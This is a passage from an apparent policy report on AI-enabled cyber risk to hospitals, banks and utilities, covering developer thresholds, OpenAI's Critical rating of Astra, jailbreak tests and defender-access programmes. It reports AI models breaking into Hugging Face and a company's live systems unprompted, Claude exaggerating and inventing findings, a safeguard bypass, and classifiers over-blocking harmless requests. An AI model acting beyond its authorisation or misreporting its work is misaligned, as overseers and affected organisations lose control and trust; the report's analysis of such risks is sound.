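The dimensions affect one another. In the researchers' example, an electricity operator accepts bad advice from an AI assistant, and the mistake puts stress on neighbouring systems. Other software then reuses the same wrong information. Recovery takes longer because the operator and the assistant's supplier haven't settled who is responsible for what. A label such as "supplier compromise" would describe how the trouble began but not why it became so large.

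The framework has no probabilities or damage figures, so it can't replace the SaferAI formula. Much of it also concerns AI that infrastructure companies install themselves, rather than models that attackers use. It is more useful as a checklist of five dimensions, and a hacking score alone covers part of one.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* quantifies the risk from malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, so that a single release can hit thousands of organisations. The study splits the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to act and the resulting damage. Willingness is a separate factor because a worm is hard to control and could easily damage the attacker's own country, which may deter even capable attackers.

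The researchers surveyed security experts and successful forecasters about a hypothetical scenario in which frontier AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite tools. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This was a pilot survey, and the answers depend on a scenario that may never happen. But these sums are so much larger than the $102 million in the ransomware case that even an exact ransomware estimate could leave out most of the risk.

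### What attackers have done so far

Real cases of misuse provide a fairly weak check on all these estimates. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data and had threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

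In SaferAI's ransomware model, a ten-person gang without AI makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds in about 13. One criminal with Claude may have done better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this criminal only stole data, while the gangs in the model also have to lock their victims' systems. Still, it suggests that a gang's size is becoming a poor guide to how much damage it can do.

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude's output also exaggerated findings and sometimes included made-up ones, so the attackers had to check it.

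This is one of the few public cases with figures for both attempts and successes. If "a small number" means two to four, the success rate was roughly 7% to 13%. That is close to the 6.4% in the ransomware case, but probably by coincidence, because the attackers, targets and aims were so different.

Newer cases suggest that AI models are acting more independently of human operators. The attacker who used Claude and GPT models against Mexican government bodies last winter tried and failed to log in to a water utility's industrial gateway. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), from the cyber insurer Resilience, describes two firsts that security researchers documented in the first half of the year. One was a ransomware operation that ran from start to finish without a human in control. The other was an AI model that broke into a company's live systems on its own, which may not count as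 misuse if nobody told it to. Resilience calls these "important warning shots" but thinks media attention may be focused on the wrong part of the problem.

All of these cases reached the public because somebody noticed them. A developer can watch for misuse on its own service, but not on a copy of a model running on a criminal's computer. Failed attacks mostly go unrecorded, so the records are much better evidence that an attack is possible than of how often it happens. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

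As of November, experts had not seen attacks that exploit software flaws increase in line with the number of flaws that vendors were fixing. This counts against the more alarming estimates, because if AI had already multiplied successful attacks, some sign of it should probably have appeared in this trend. The increase may be delayed, since criminals need time to change how they work, or defenders may be fixing flaws quickly enough to prevent it.

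### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Insurers usually estimate losses from records of past claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they lack the necessary data on how often AI losses occur and how large they are. It proposes that NIST run a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the US system for collecting aviation safety reports.

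A database would help with frequent, moderate losses, but it would contain nothing about a disaster that has never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests copying the US government's approach to terrorism insurance. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress set up a programme under which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has also asked insurers for data each year, and this exercise now includes estimating what a hypothetical attack would cost them.

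In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider around the same time. The Treasury specifies the exact location, the kinds of buildings affected and that the cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer calculates its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay. A contractor combines the answers so that the Treasury doesn't see individual companies' figures. All but the smallest insurers have to take part, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. For an attack on nuclear power plants, one estimate exceeded $240 billion.

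Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI disasters. It would be cheap, since the terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. It would also help with the problem of shared suppliers, because insurers that cover hundreds of banks and hospitals could add up what all of them would lose if one cloud provider failed. No test on a single simulated network can do that.

They concede that an AI disaster could be much larger than a terrorist attack and could set off further disasters, so a single, precise scenario might miss most of the damage. They respond that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001, and that nobody will know whether the method works for AI until someone tries it.

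Insurers also count only what they would have to pay, so the total might barely reflect the harm to a patient whose cancer treatment starts three weeks late. More importantly, the Treasury asks what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. The exercise could greatly improve the damage figure in a formula like SaferAI's, but someone would still have to estimate the number of attackers and their chance of success.

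## Where is the threshold set, and why is it hard to set?

Even with a good estimate of the harm a model could do, someone still has to decide how much harm is too much. Several developers and governments have published thresholds for cyberattacks. Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do, some describe the damage it might cause, and none sets a separate level for banks, hospitals or water companies.

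### The published thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). However, it still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

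Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, seems to have had no cyber threshold in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists the catastrophic risks assessed under the policy as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Meta's 2025 framework starts from outcomes that the company wants to prevent. Meta won't release a model that would significantly help someone cause one of these outcomes, and it stops development if the model would uniquely make one possible and Meta can't reduce the risk. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, sort risks into green, yellow and red zones. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to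 assess risks that include cyber offence. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, defines "catastrophic risk" by casualties and cost.

| Source | Threshold for cyberattacks | Stated as | Sector named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Capability | None |
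| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Capability | None, only "critical systems" |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold among the risks assessed in April 2026 | Not applicable | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Capability, defined by the harm it adds | None |
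| Meta | Takes over a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploits unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, or enables mass scams | Outcome, and how much the model contributes | None |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Green: routine release with monitoring. Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspend development or release | Risk | None in the zones themselves |
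| EU Code of Practice | Enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks; developers define their own levels | Risk, with levels based on capability | Critical infrastructure in general |
| California's SB 53 | Contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Harm | None |

A capability threshold is easier to test than a harm threshold. AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, comes fairly close to the first outcome on Meta's list, although the models started with a foothold. No test comes as close to SB 53's harm threshold of 50 deaths.

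The harm thresholds differ greatly. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 starts at 51 casualties or just over $1 billion in property damage. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost more than $5 billion. An attack that costly might pass SB 53's threshold, if lost business counts as property damage, but would cause only a few percent of the damage in OpenAI's definition.

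Neither figure suits attacks on hospitals. Neprash and colleagues' study implies that six years of ransomware attacks on American hospitals caused 69 to 76 deaths, so a typical attack would cause far fewer than 50. An attack on a supplier that hospitals share might come near 50, but investigators would have to trace the deaths to the attack. After the Synnovis attack, tracing a single death took about a year.

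SB 53's definition also has a gap for misuse. The part on cyberattacks covers those that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover an attack on a hospital in which a criminal gang closely steers the model, even if many people die.

Some of the reasoning behind the thresholds does refer to sectors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions attacks on "critical systems", in wording close to the EU Code's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three catastrophic scenarios that the company used to design its safeguards: an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance "with multibillion-dollar consequences". Hospitals presumably count as other critical infrastructure. A $5 billion loss would fit the financial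 scenario but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the framework's definition of severe harm.

### How a Critical model reached the public

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it in mid-November 2026. It had done the same with GPT-6 Astra in September, and most of its published reasoning dates from then.

At the Critical level, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them when it wrote the rule, and the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the omission. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

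OpenAI had not finished rewriting its framework when it announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the new framework as future work.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted a large training run on August 28. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the release followed two days later.

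Whether this satisfied the rule about halting depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI said the safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but gave no figure for how much risk remained or how much would have been too much. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The full safeguards report is confidential, partly because it could help attackers.

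The published evidence on misuse mostly concerns how hard the safeguards are to get past. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyberattack jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone tried ten such prompts at random and each independently had a 91.5% chance of failing, the chance that all ten would fail would be 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%. That test covered only the model, but OpenAI also runs monitors that can block an answer. Four outside companies tested the model and safeguards together and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added fixes.

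OpenAI said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to GPT-6.2 Astra, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But it also reported that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests, and that it had adjusted what they refuse in response. Mowshowitz thinks this fixed only part of the problem. Both of OpenAI's statements may be true, because stronger monitoring could make up for a less resistant model, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the whole system got safer.

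AISI's support for the rating is valuable because the institute had no product to sell. It tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, as Constantin reports, and published the results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared. But AISI had switched the safeguards off, so the results are not evidence that the safeguards are good enough, which is the other half of OpenAI's case.

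The rating required some judgement. In OpenAI's test, experts supervised GPT-6 Astra without guiding it, and it successfully attacked both a browser and the core of an operating system. The first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of its normal protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on targets it considered fully hardened. The definition of Critical requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and people could reasonably disagree about how many systems that means and whether a browser is a critical system. To its credit, OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

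Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, though it says in a footnote that its scaling policy did not require this. The model had crossed no cyber threshold. Another developer released a model that had crossed its own highest cyber threshold, so thresholds alone did not determine either decision.

### Tests wear out

Developers need a test that is hard enough to distinguish models above the threshold from those below it, but such tests soon become too easy. On one set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag tasks and another test it had used to identify High models, because recent models scored too close to the maximum.

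Some replacement tests are already almost too easy when they are released. OpenAI introduced SRE-Bench in September to test whether a model can work out how a program operates without seeing its source code. The tasks were new and private, so models could not have memorised the answers. Astra solved 99.2% of them when given four tries at each.

Testers can respond by using newer material. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with 20 recent flaws because it suspected that Astra's perfect score on the original came partly from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with another that it remembered. The company also relies on experts who test the model on real software in a laboratory. Real software should stay hard to attack as long as its makers keep improving it, but these tests take days of specialists' time and are harder to repeat exactly for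 each new model.

OpenAI's scale also has no cyber level above Critical. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating, although the newer model took over Zero Energy for well under half the cost. If a model next year can do the same to a large bank with a full security team, it will get that rating too, so the rating won't help a bank decide how worried to be.

### One model can have several scores

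Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten long hacking exercises at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If a regulator had set the threshold at 75%, Astra would exceed it only if the regulator counted the share of exercises solved at least once rather than the average success rate.

More money and better software can also raise a model's score. In the expert-led tests, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. A better harness, the software used to run the model, can raise the score so much that a model released below the threshold in March could exceed it by June with a harness someone else built.

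OpenAI partly deals with this by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software it has, and by treating any result as "a lower bound". It also promises to reassess its tests as methods improve. That seems right, but the published threshold doesn't specify a budget, so two honest testers could reach different verdicts on the same model.

A sector's threshold could use a budget based on the threat scenario. A few thousand dollars and a week might be realistic for a criminal gang attacking a small hospital. Testers would have to allow far more money and time, and probably a team, for a state trying to get into a settlement system.

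### Defenders need the same skill

A hospital's security team may need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will agree to take a system offline and fix it. That proof is often a working exploit, which an attacker could also use.

OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks asking for such proofs with its normal safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. The model's ability was presumably the same in both cases, and the difference came from which users each setting was meant for.

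A capability threshold can't distinguish between those two people. Its supporters can reply that it doesn't have to, because crossing it should trigger closer scrutiny, and access rules can then separate attackers from security staff. That works reasonably well for a large bank that can go through vetting, but less well for a water company with no security staff. The water company may never apply for access, and would then face attackers using the new capability without being able to use it for its own defense.

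In principle, a harm threshold should count the harm a model causes minus the harm it helps prevent. The definition in SB 53 does not subtract prevented harm, and doing so would require estimating the damage from attacks that never happened. A developer can always claim that the benefits to defenders are large, and that claim is hard to disprove.

### "Hardened" leaves out the weakest targets

OpenAI's definitions mostly cover well-defended targets. This makes sense if the aim is to identify models that could defeat even good security. But many hospitals and local utilities lack good security, so a model that fails against every hardened network might still be able to shut down a rural hospital.

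There is some evidence that harm starts well below the published levels. By August 2025, the criminal described earlier had used Claude to steal data, possibly from health care providers. OpenAI says it did not treat any of its models as High in cybersecurity until February 2026. The two companies' models differ, but they were similar enough in ability at the time to suggest that a model can help attack a health organisation without being High.

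OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. A developer can't run its most expensive safeguards for every risk. But a high bar leaves small hospitals without a published threshold for judging when their own risk has changed. It also makes sense only if the lesser harms stay small in total. If one model makes it easy to attack 500 poorly defended hospitals in a month, the total harm could be very large even though no single attack would count as severe.

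A general cyber threshold poses a different problem for utilities, because it would either combine hacking skill with knowledge of industrial processes or ignore that knowledge. A threshold for water companies would have to include a test on industrial controllers, such as *PLCBench*, and set separate levels for minor interference and lasting damage.

### Defences change after the threshold is set

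Thresholds often include a comparison with the world at a particular time. OpenAI tracks a danger only if existing tools could not already produce it, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline. Its High level refers to "existing bottlenecks" in cyberattacks. By late 2026, attackers can download fairly capable models and defenders use AI to look for flaws, so removing a bottleneck from 2021 may matter more or less than OpenAI expected.

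The meaning of "hardened" also changes over time. A network that follows today's best practice might be an easy target in two years. If defenders improve quickly, a threshold that looks sensible now could end up restricting models that no longer do much harm. Someone has to review the threshold regularly, using information about how fast banks and hospitals are fixing their systems. Some supervisors have that information, but AI developers mostly don't.

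Under the framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less when attackers can use the other model. This is a fair way to measure how much one company adds to the danger. But a bank faces the total danger, which the other model has increased, and this clause might lower the requirements on OpenAI at the same time. A threshold meant to protect a sector would have to trigger a response in the sector itself, such as faster patching, when restricting one more model no longer helps.

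### There are no disasters to count

No known cyberattack has killed thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but this record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such an attack were 9.5% every year, the chance of going 30 years without one would be (1 − 0.095)³⁰, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, we therefore could not rule out a yearly chance of almost one in ten after 30 years without an attack. The record is even less useful for predicting the next few years, because past attackers did not have frontier AI models.

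There are no recorded cases of a model causing severe harm, so nobody can set a threshold by checking how often models with a certain score have caused it. OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework and argues that new dangers may need strong safeguards before any harm has happened. That argument does not help much with deciding where the threshold should go, because almost any level is consistent with a record of no harm.

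Smaller incidents can supply some of the missing evidence. Before its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored some of its training and testing, but not every run in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring after the breach, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models being monitored, according to OpenAI. The incident apparently changed the company's practice more than many test scores had. Near misses in finance or health care could provide similar evidence if institutions reported them, but few countries have stable arrangements for such reporting.

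### Developers mark their own work

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, tested the model, decided that it qualified and then decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. Each of those steps involved judgement. OpenAI also earns money from the release, and even if everyone involved was honest, a company under pressure from competitors may tend to make those judgements in its own favour.

The record so far is better than this suggests. OpenAI could easily have avoided trouble by citing Irregular's failed attacks on hardened targets and rating Astra High, but it published a rating that brought delays and extra costs. Developers also know their models best, and a government that set the thresholds alone might choose tests that were out of date before the rules took effect.

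The second decision, about safeguards, is harder to defend. AISI could check the first decision independently. For the second, outside testers worked for OpenAI and measured success by OpenAI's criteria, and nobody outside the company had to agree before the release.

California and the EU both still let AI developers choose their own capability thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU Code asks developers to define risk levels and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Bank regulators normally set the minimum capital a bank must hold, but they have decades of bank failures to learn from, and an AI regulator would have almost nothing comparable.

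### The American threshold is secret

GPT-6.2 Astra seems likely to meet the US government's classified criteria for a "covered frontier model". A hospital cannot find out whether the model is covered, or whether the agencies considered hospitals when they set the threshold.

The reasons for keeping the tests secret mostly don't apply to the threshold. OpenAI publishes its two-sentence definition of Critical but withholds the names of the products that Astra broke into. The government could likewise publish a general description of what a covered model can do and keep the exercises classified. If the description overlooks industrial equipment, utilities could then at least object.

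### What might work better

One proposal is to add a warning level below the threshold, so that people have time to prepare. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI use a yellow zone for this. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. OpenAI's announcement of August 7 was an improvised warning, made less than four weeks before the release. That may have been enough time for OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring, but not for a hospital to replace its old computers.

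The warning has to come early enough for the slowest people who need it. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task a model can complete grows nearly sixfold in a year. To give hospitals 12 months' notice, the warning would therefore have to go off when models could handle tasks about a sixth as long as those at the threshold. Progress has since been faster, so the warning would probably need to come even earlier. A warning that only the developer acts on is of little use to hospitals, so it would also have to reach them, ideally through an organisation such as Health-ISAC that already sends them alerts.

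Others would prefer limits stated directly as harm, which make the threshold's purpose obvious and can differ by sector. For payments, the limit might be a day without settlement; for hospitals, a certain number of missed or delayed treatments; and for water, a certain number of homes without a safe supply. Each limit also needs a probability, because no model can be shown to have zero chance of contributing to a lost day of payments. Somebody must choose whether one chance in a hundred a year is acceptable, or one in ten thousand.

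Harm limits are weak mainly because current estimates are too rough to enforce them. In the SaferAI ransomware case, the simulated damage with AI ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. A limit of $1 billion would fall within that range, so the same estimate could support approval or refusal. Better figures on attackers, recovery times and shared suppliers would narrow the range, but for now a harm limit is more useful for choosing which capabilities to test than for deciding whether a model passes.

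A safety margin means acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, to allow for measurement error. Developers following the EU Code are asked to include one. Part of the margin is easy to calculate. Suppose a model becomes unacceptable when it can take over a certain network in half of its attempts, and testers can do only 12 runs. By the Wilson rule used earlier, three successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. The testers would therefore have to act at three successes, a measured rate of only 25%.

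That covers only chance. The margin would also have to allow for better harnesses, larger budgets and the gap between the test network and a real one, and the last is probably the largest. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model on a standard company network and on realistic copies of a bank, a hospital and a water plant. Without one, a margin for any one sector would be mostly guesswork. But a very wide margin would keep useful models from defenders.

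The last proposal is for the developer to write out a full case that a release is acceptable, with evidence for each step, and have someone else look for flaws in it. Nuclear operators and railways already write such documents, called safety cases. OpenAI's system cards are a partial version. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI could still argue that its models were safe largely because they weren't capable enough to do severe damage. It gave up that argument with Astra, so its case now depends mainly on whether the safeguards work and how quickly the company notices when they fail.

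A written case suits sectors better than a single score because it can include a separate argument for each sector. For hospitals, OpenAI would have to explain how many attackers might get past the safeguards, what they could do to a hospital with no night-time security staff, and how long care would be disrupted. Hospitals would have to supply much of this information. A weak case could still sound convincing, especially to readers who knew less about the model than the people who wrote it. A reviewer would need access to the confidential evidence, some knowledge of how hospitals fail, and the power to refuse a release. AISI has some of that access and health authorities have that knowledge, but at present no public body in Britain or the United States has a clear legal power to refuse a release on those grounds.

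## What happens when a model is judged dangerous?

A developer that considers a model dangerous can withhold it, give selected defenders early access, or sell it widely with safeguards that block the worst uses. Governments and supervisors can also warn the sectors at risk and help them fix their software. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used several of these responses at once.

Holding a model back only delays the danger, because other developers catch up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. How much the delay helps a hospital depends on whether anyone uses that time to fix the software the hospital runs.

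### Defenders first

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to use that time. On April 7 the company gave Mythos Preview to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of the named partners were large technology and security companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and none of them was a hospital or utility.

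The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software. Automated tests had run the faulty line in the video software five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed both flaws.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations outside the programme spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic changed its policy on sharing findings, amid complaints that restrictions could disadvantage smaller organisations. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had told the company that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. He had a point, since a flaw in shared software endangers every firm that uses it, including those without access to the model.

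On June 2 Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, some of them in power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to organisations whose failure would affect the most people is a sensible way to ration access, but a rural hospital would always be a low priority and has to hope that its suppliers get access early.

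OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May, which vets defenders and gives them models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.5 with looser limits for most defenders and reserved the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for advanced work, according to its *Daybreak* (2026).

Anthropic's June release combined restricted access with safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help, while a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Much of the burden falls on legitimate security staff, because looking for a flaw to fix resembles looking for one to exploit.

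### When access stopped

The US export controls barring foreign nationals from both models reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on June 12, three days after that release. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all of them.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified some software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says much weaker models could do the same. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability, but the order it prompted still took Mythos 5 away from defenders.

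On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, while Anthropic was still discussing access for other partners, including foreign ones. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

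A week later the ESRB complained that access to these models "cannot be assumed". At first neither company had offered its restricted model to EU counterparts. Both companies later admitted some EU institutions to their programmes, though not in every member state. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models.

The ESRB described Glasswing as "effectively halted", which was probably too strong by the time it published. The controls had already ended, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had said that its other models were unaffected, so partners could presumably have kept using the older Mythos Preview. But the ESRB's main complaint still holds, because a foreign government had removed a defensive tool in one evening. The ESRB thinks the US government might impose lasting controls on such models, as governments once did with encryption.

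Europe did have some access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had joined Glasswing. OpenAI said in June that it had arrangements with ENISA, France and Germany. These arrangements don't necessarily allow a small bank in Slovenia, for example, to use either company's model.

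### How many flaws did anyone fix?

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, compares two versions of it:

| Anthropic's ledger | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
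| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Only 0.6% of all the findings are marked as fixed, but most of the rest are not yet on the public list. Without duplicates and withdrawn entries, that list contains about 5,300 flaws, and after seven months maintainers have fixed only about 4% of them.

The ledger probably understates how many flaws have been fixed. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, himself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, many presumably in their own private code. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many of these the partners had fixed.

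Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because defenders reached the flaws first, so it is weak evidence of exaggeration.

People cannot check possible flaws as fast as models find them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic has started sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the 25 he had judged, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones. That means 24% were real flaws, against the 94.2% that Anthropic claims for its findings overall. Other tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so the rate may be higher for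 other projects, but their maintainers still have to check the reports.

OpenAI's equivalent scheme, Patch the Planet, pays experts to check findings before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 858 issues in 41 projects, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers accepted. That is about one accepted patch for every six issues, a much better ratio than Glasswing's, but on far fewer findings. The two companies may also count differently. OpenAI also reports more than 500,000 fixed findings from its Codex Security scanner, but that figure is less informative because the findings were classed as fixed automatically. Human reviewers had marked about 70,000 as fixed.

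### Where the programmes stand now

In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single group of partners with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these terms:

| Level | Intended for | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Everyday security work, including at most infrastructure operators | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Professional testers who imitate attackers | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
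| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every new application for that level together with the US government, so a European payment operator would need to satisfy both. The ESRB's worry therefore applies most to the organisations that matter most to it. The public evidence doesn't include a test on a bank transfer system, but someone with this access could in principle run one.

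In August, OpenAI split Daybreak into Blue, for general defensive work, and Red, for approved research into exploiting flaws. On November 5, it gave members *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes.

Both programmes are far wider than they were in the spring, but part of the head start has gone. Anyone has been able to buy GPT-6.2 Astra since mid-November, so only safeguards now keep many attackers from using its hacking skills.

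### Tools without staff

In September OpenAI promised $1 billion over six months to help poorly funded defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. Water companies, electricity grids, local governments and community banks have priority. OpenAI doesn't list hospitals, but it does list nonprofits, and many hospitals are nonprofits. The following week OpenAI said it would approve every verified US government body, including state, local and tribal ones, for Daybreak Blue at half price.

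Credit pays for computing, but a rural hospital with one IT technician mainly lacks staff. If a scan produces 300 findings, the technician has to work out which ones matter, contact the suppliers and schedule a time to switch systems off. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes a pilot to train state and local defenders. Such training addresses the shortage of skill more directly than credit does.

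The entry requirements are also an obstacle. From December 15, even Anthropic's lowest level requires login checks that resist phishing and bans long-lived access keys. The rules are reasonable because a criminal who stole a member's account would also get access to the model. But the water companies that most need help may have the hardest time meeting them.

Small operators also own very little code. Anthropic's scanning product checks software that the customer owns, but a hospital mostly runs software it has bought and can't repair. The hospital therefore benefits more from having the supplier fix that software than from getting access to a model itself.

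Buying the results from someone else is more realistic. Anthropic lets approved security companies use its models on a client's behalf, provided the companies' staff review what the client receives. It is also making Mythos 5 available through other companies' products, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The customer receives alerts or patches, though someone at the hospital still has to install the patches. The customer can't give the model instructions, which also makes misuse harder.

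### The clearinghouse

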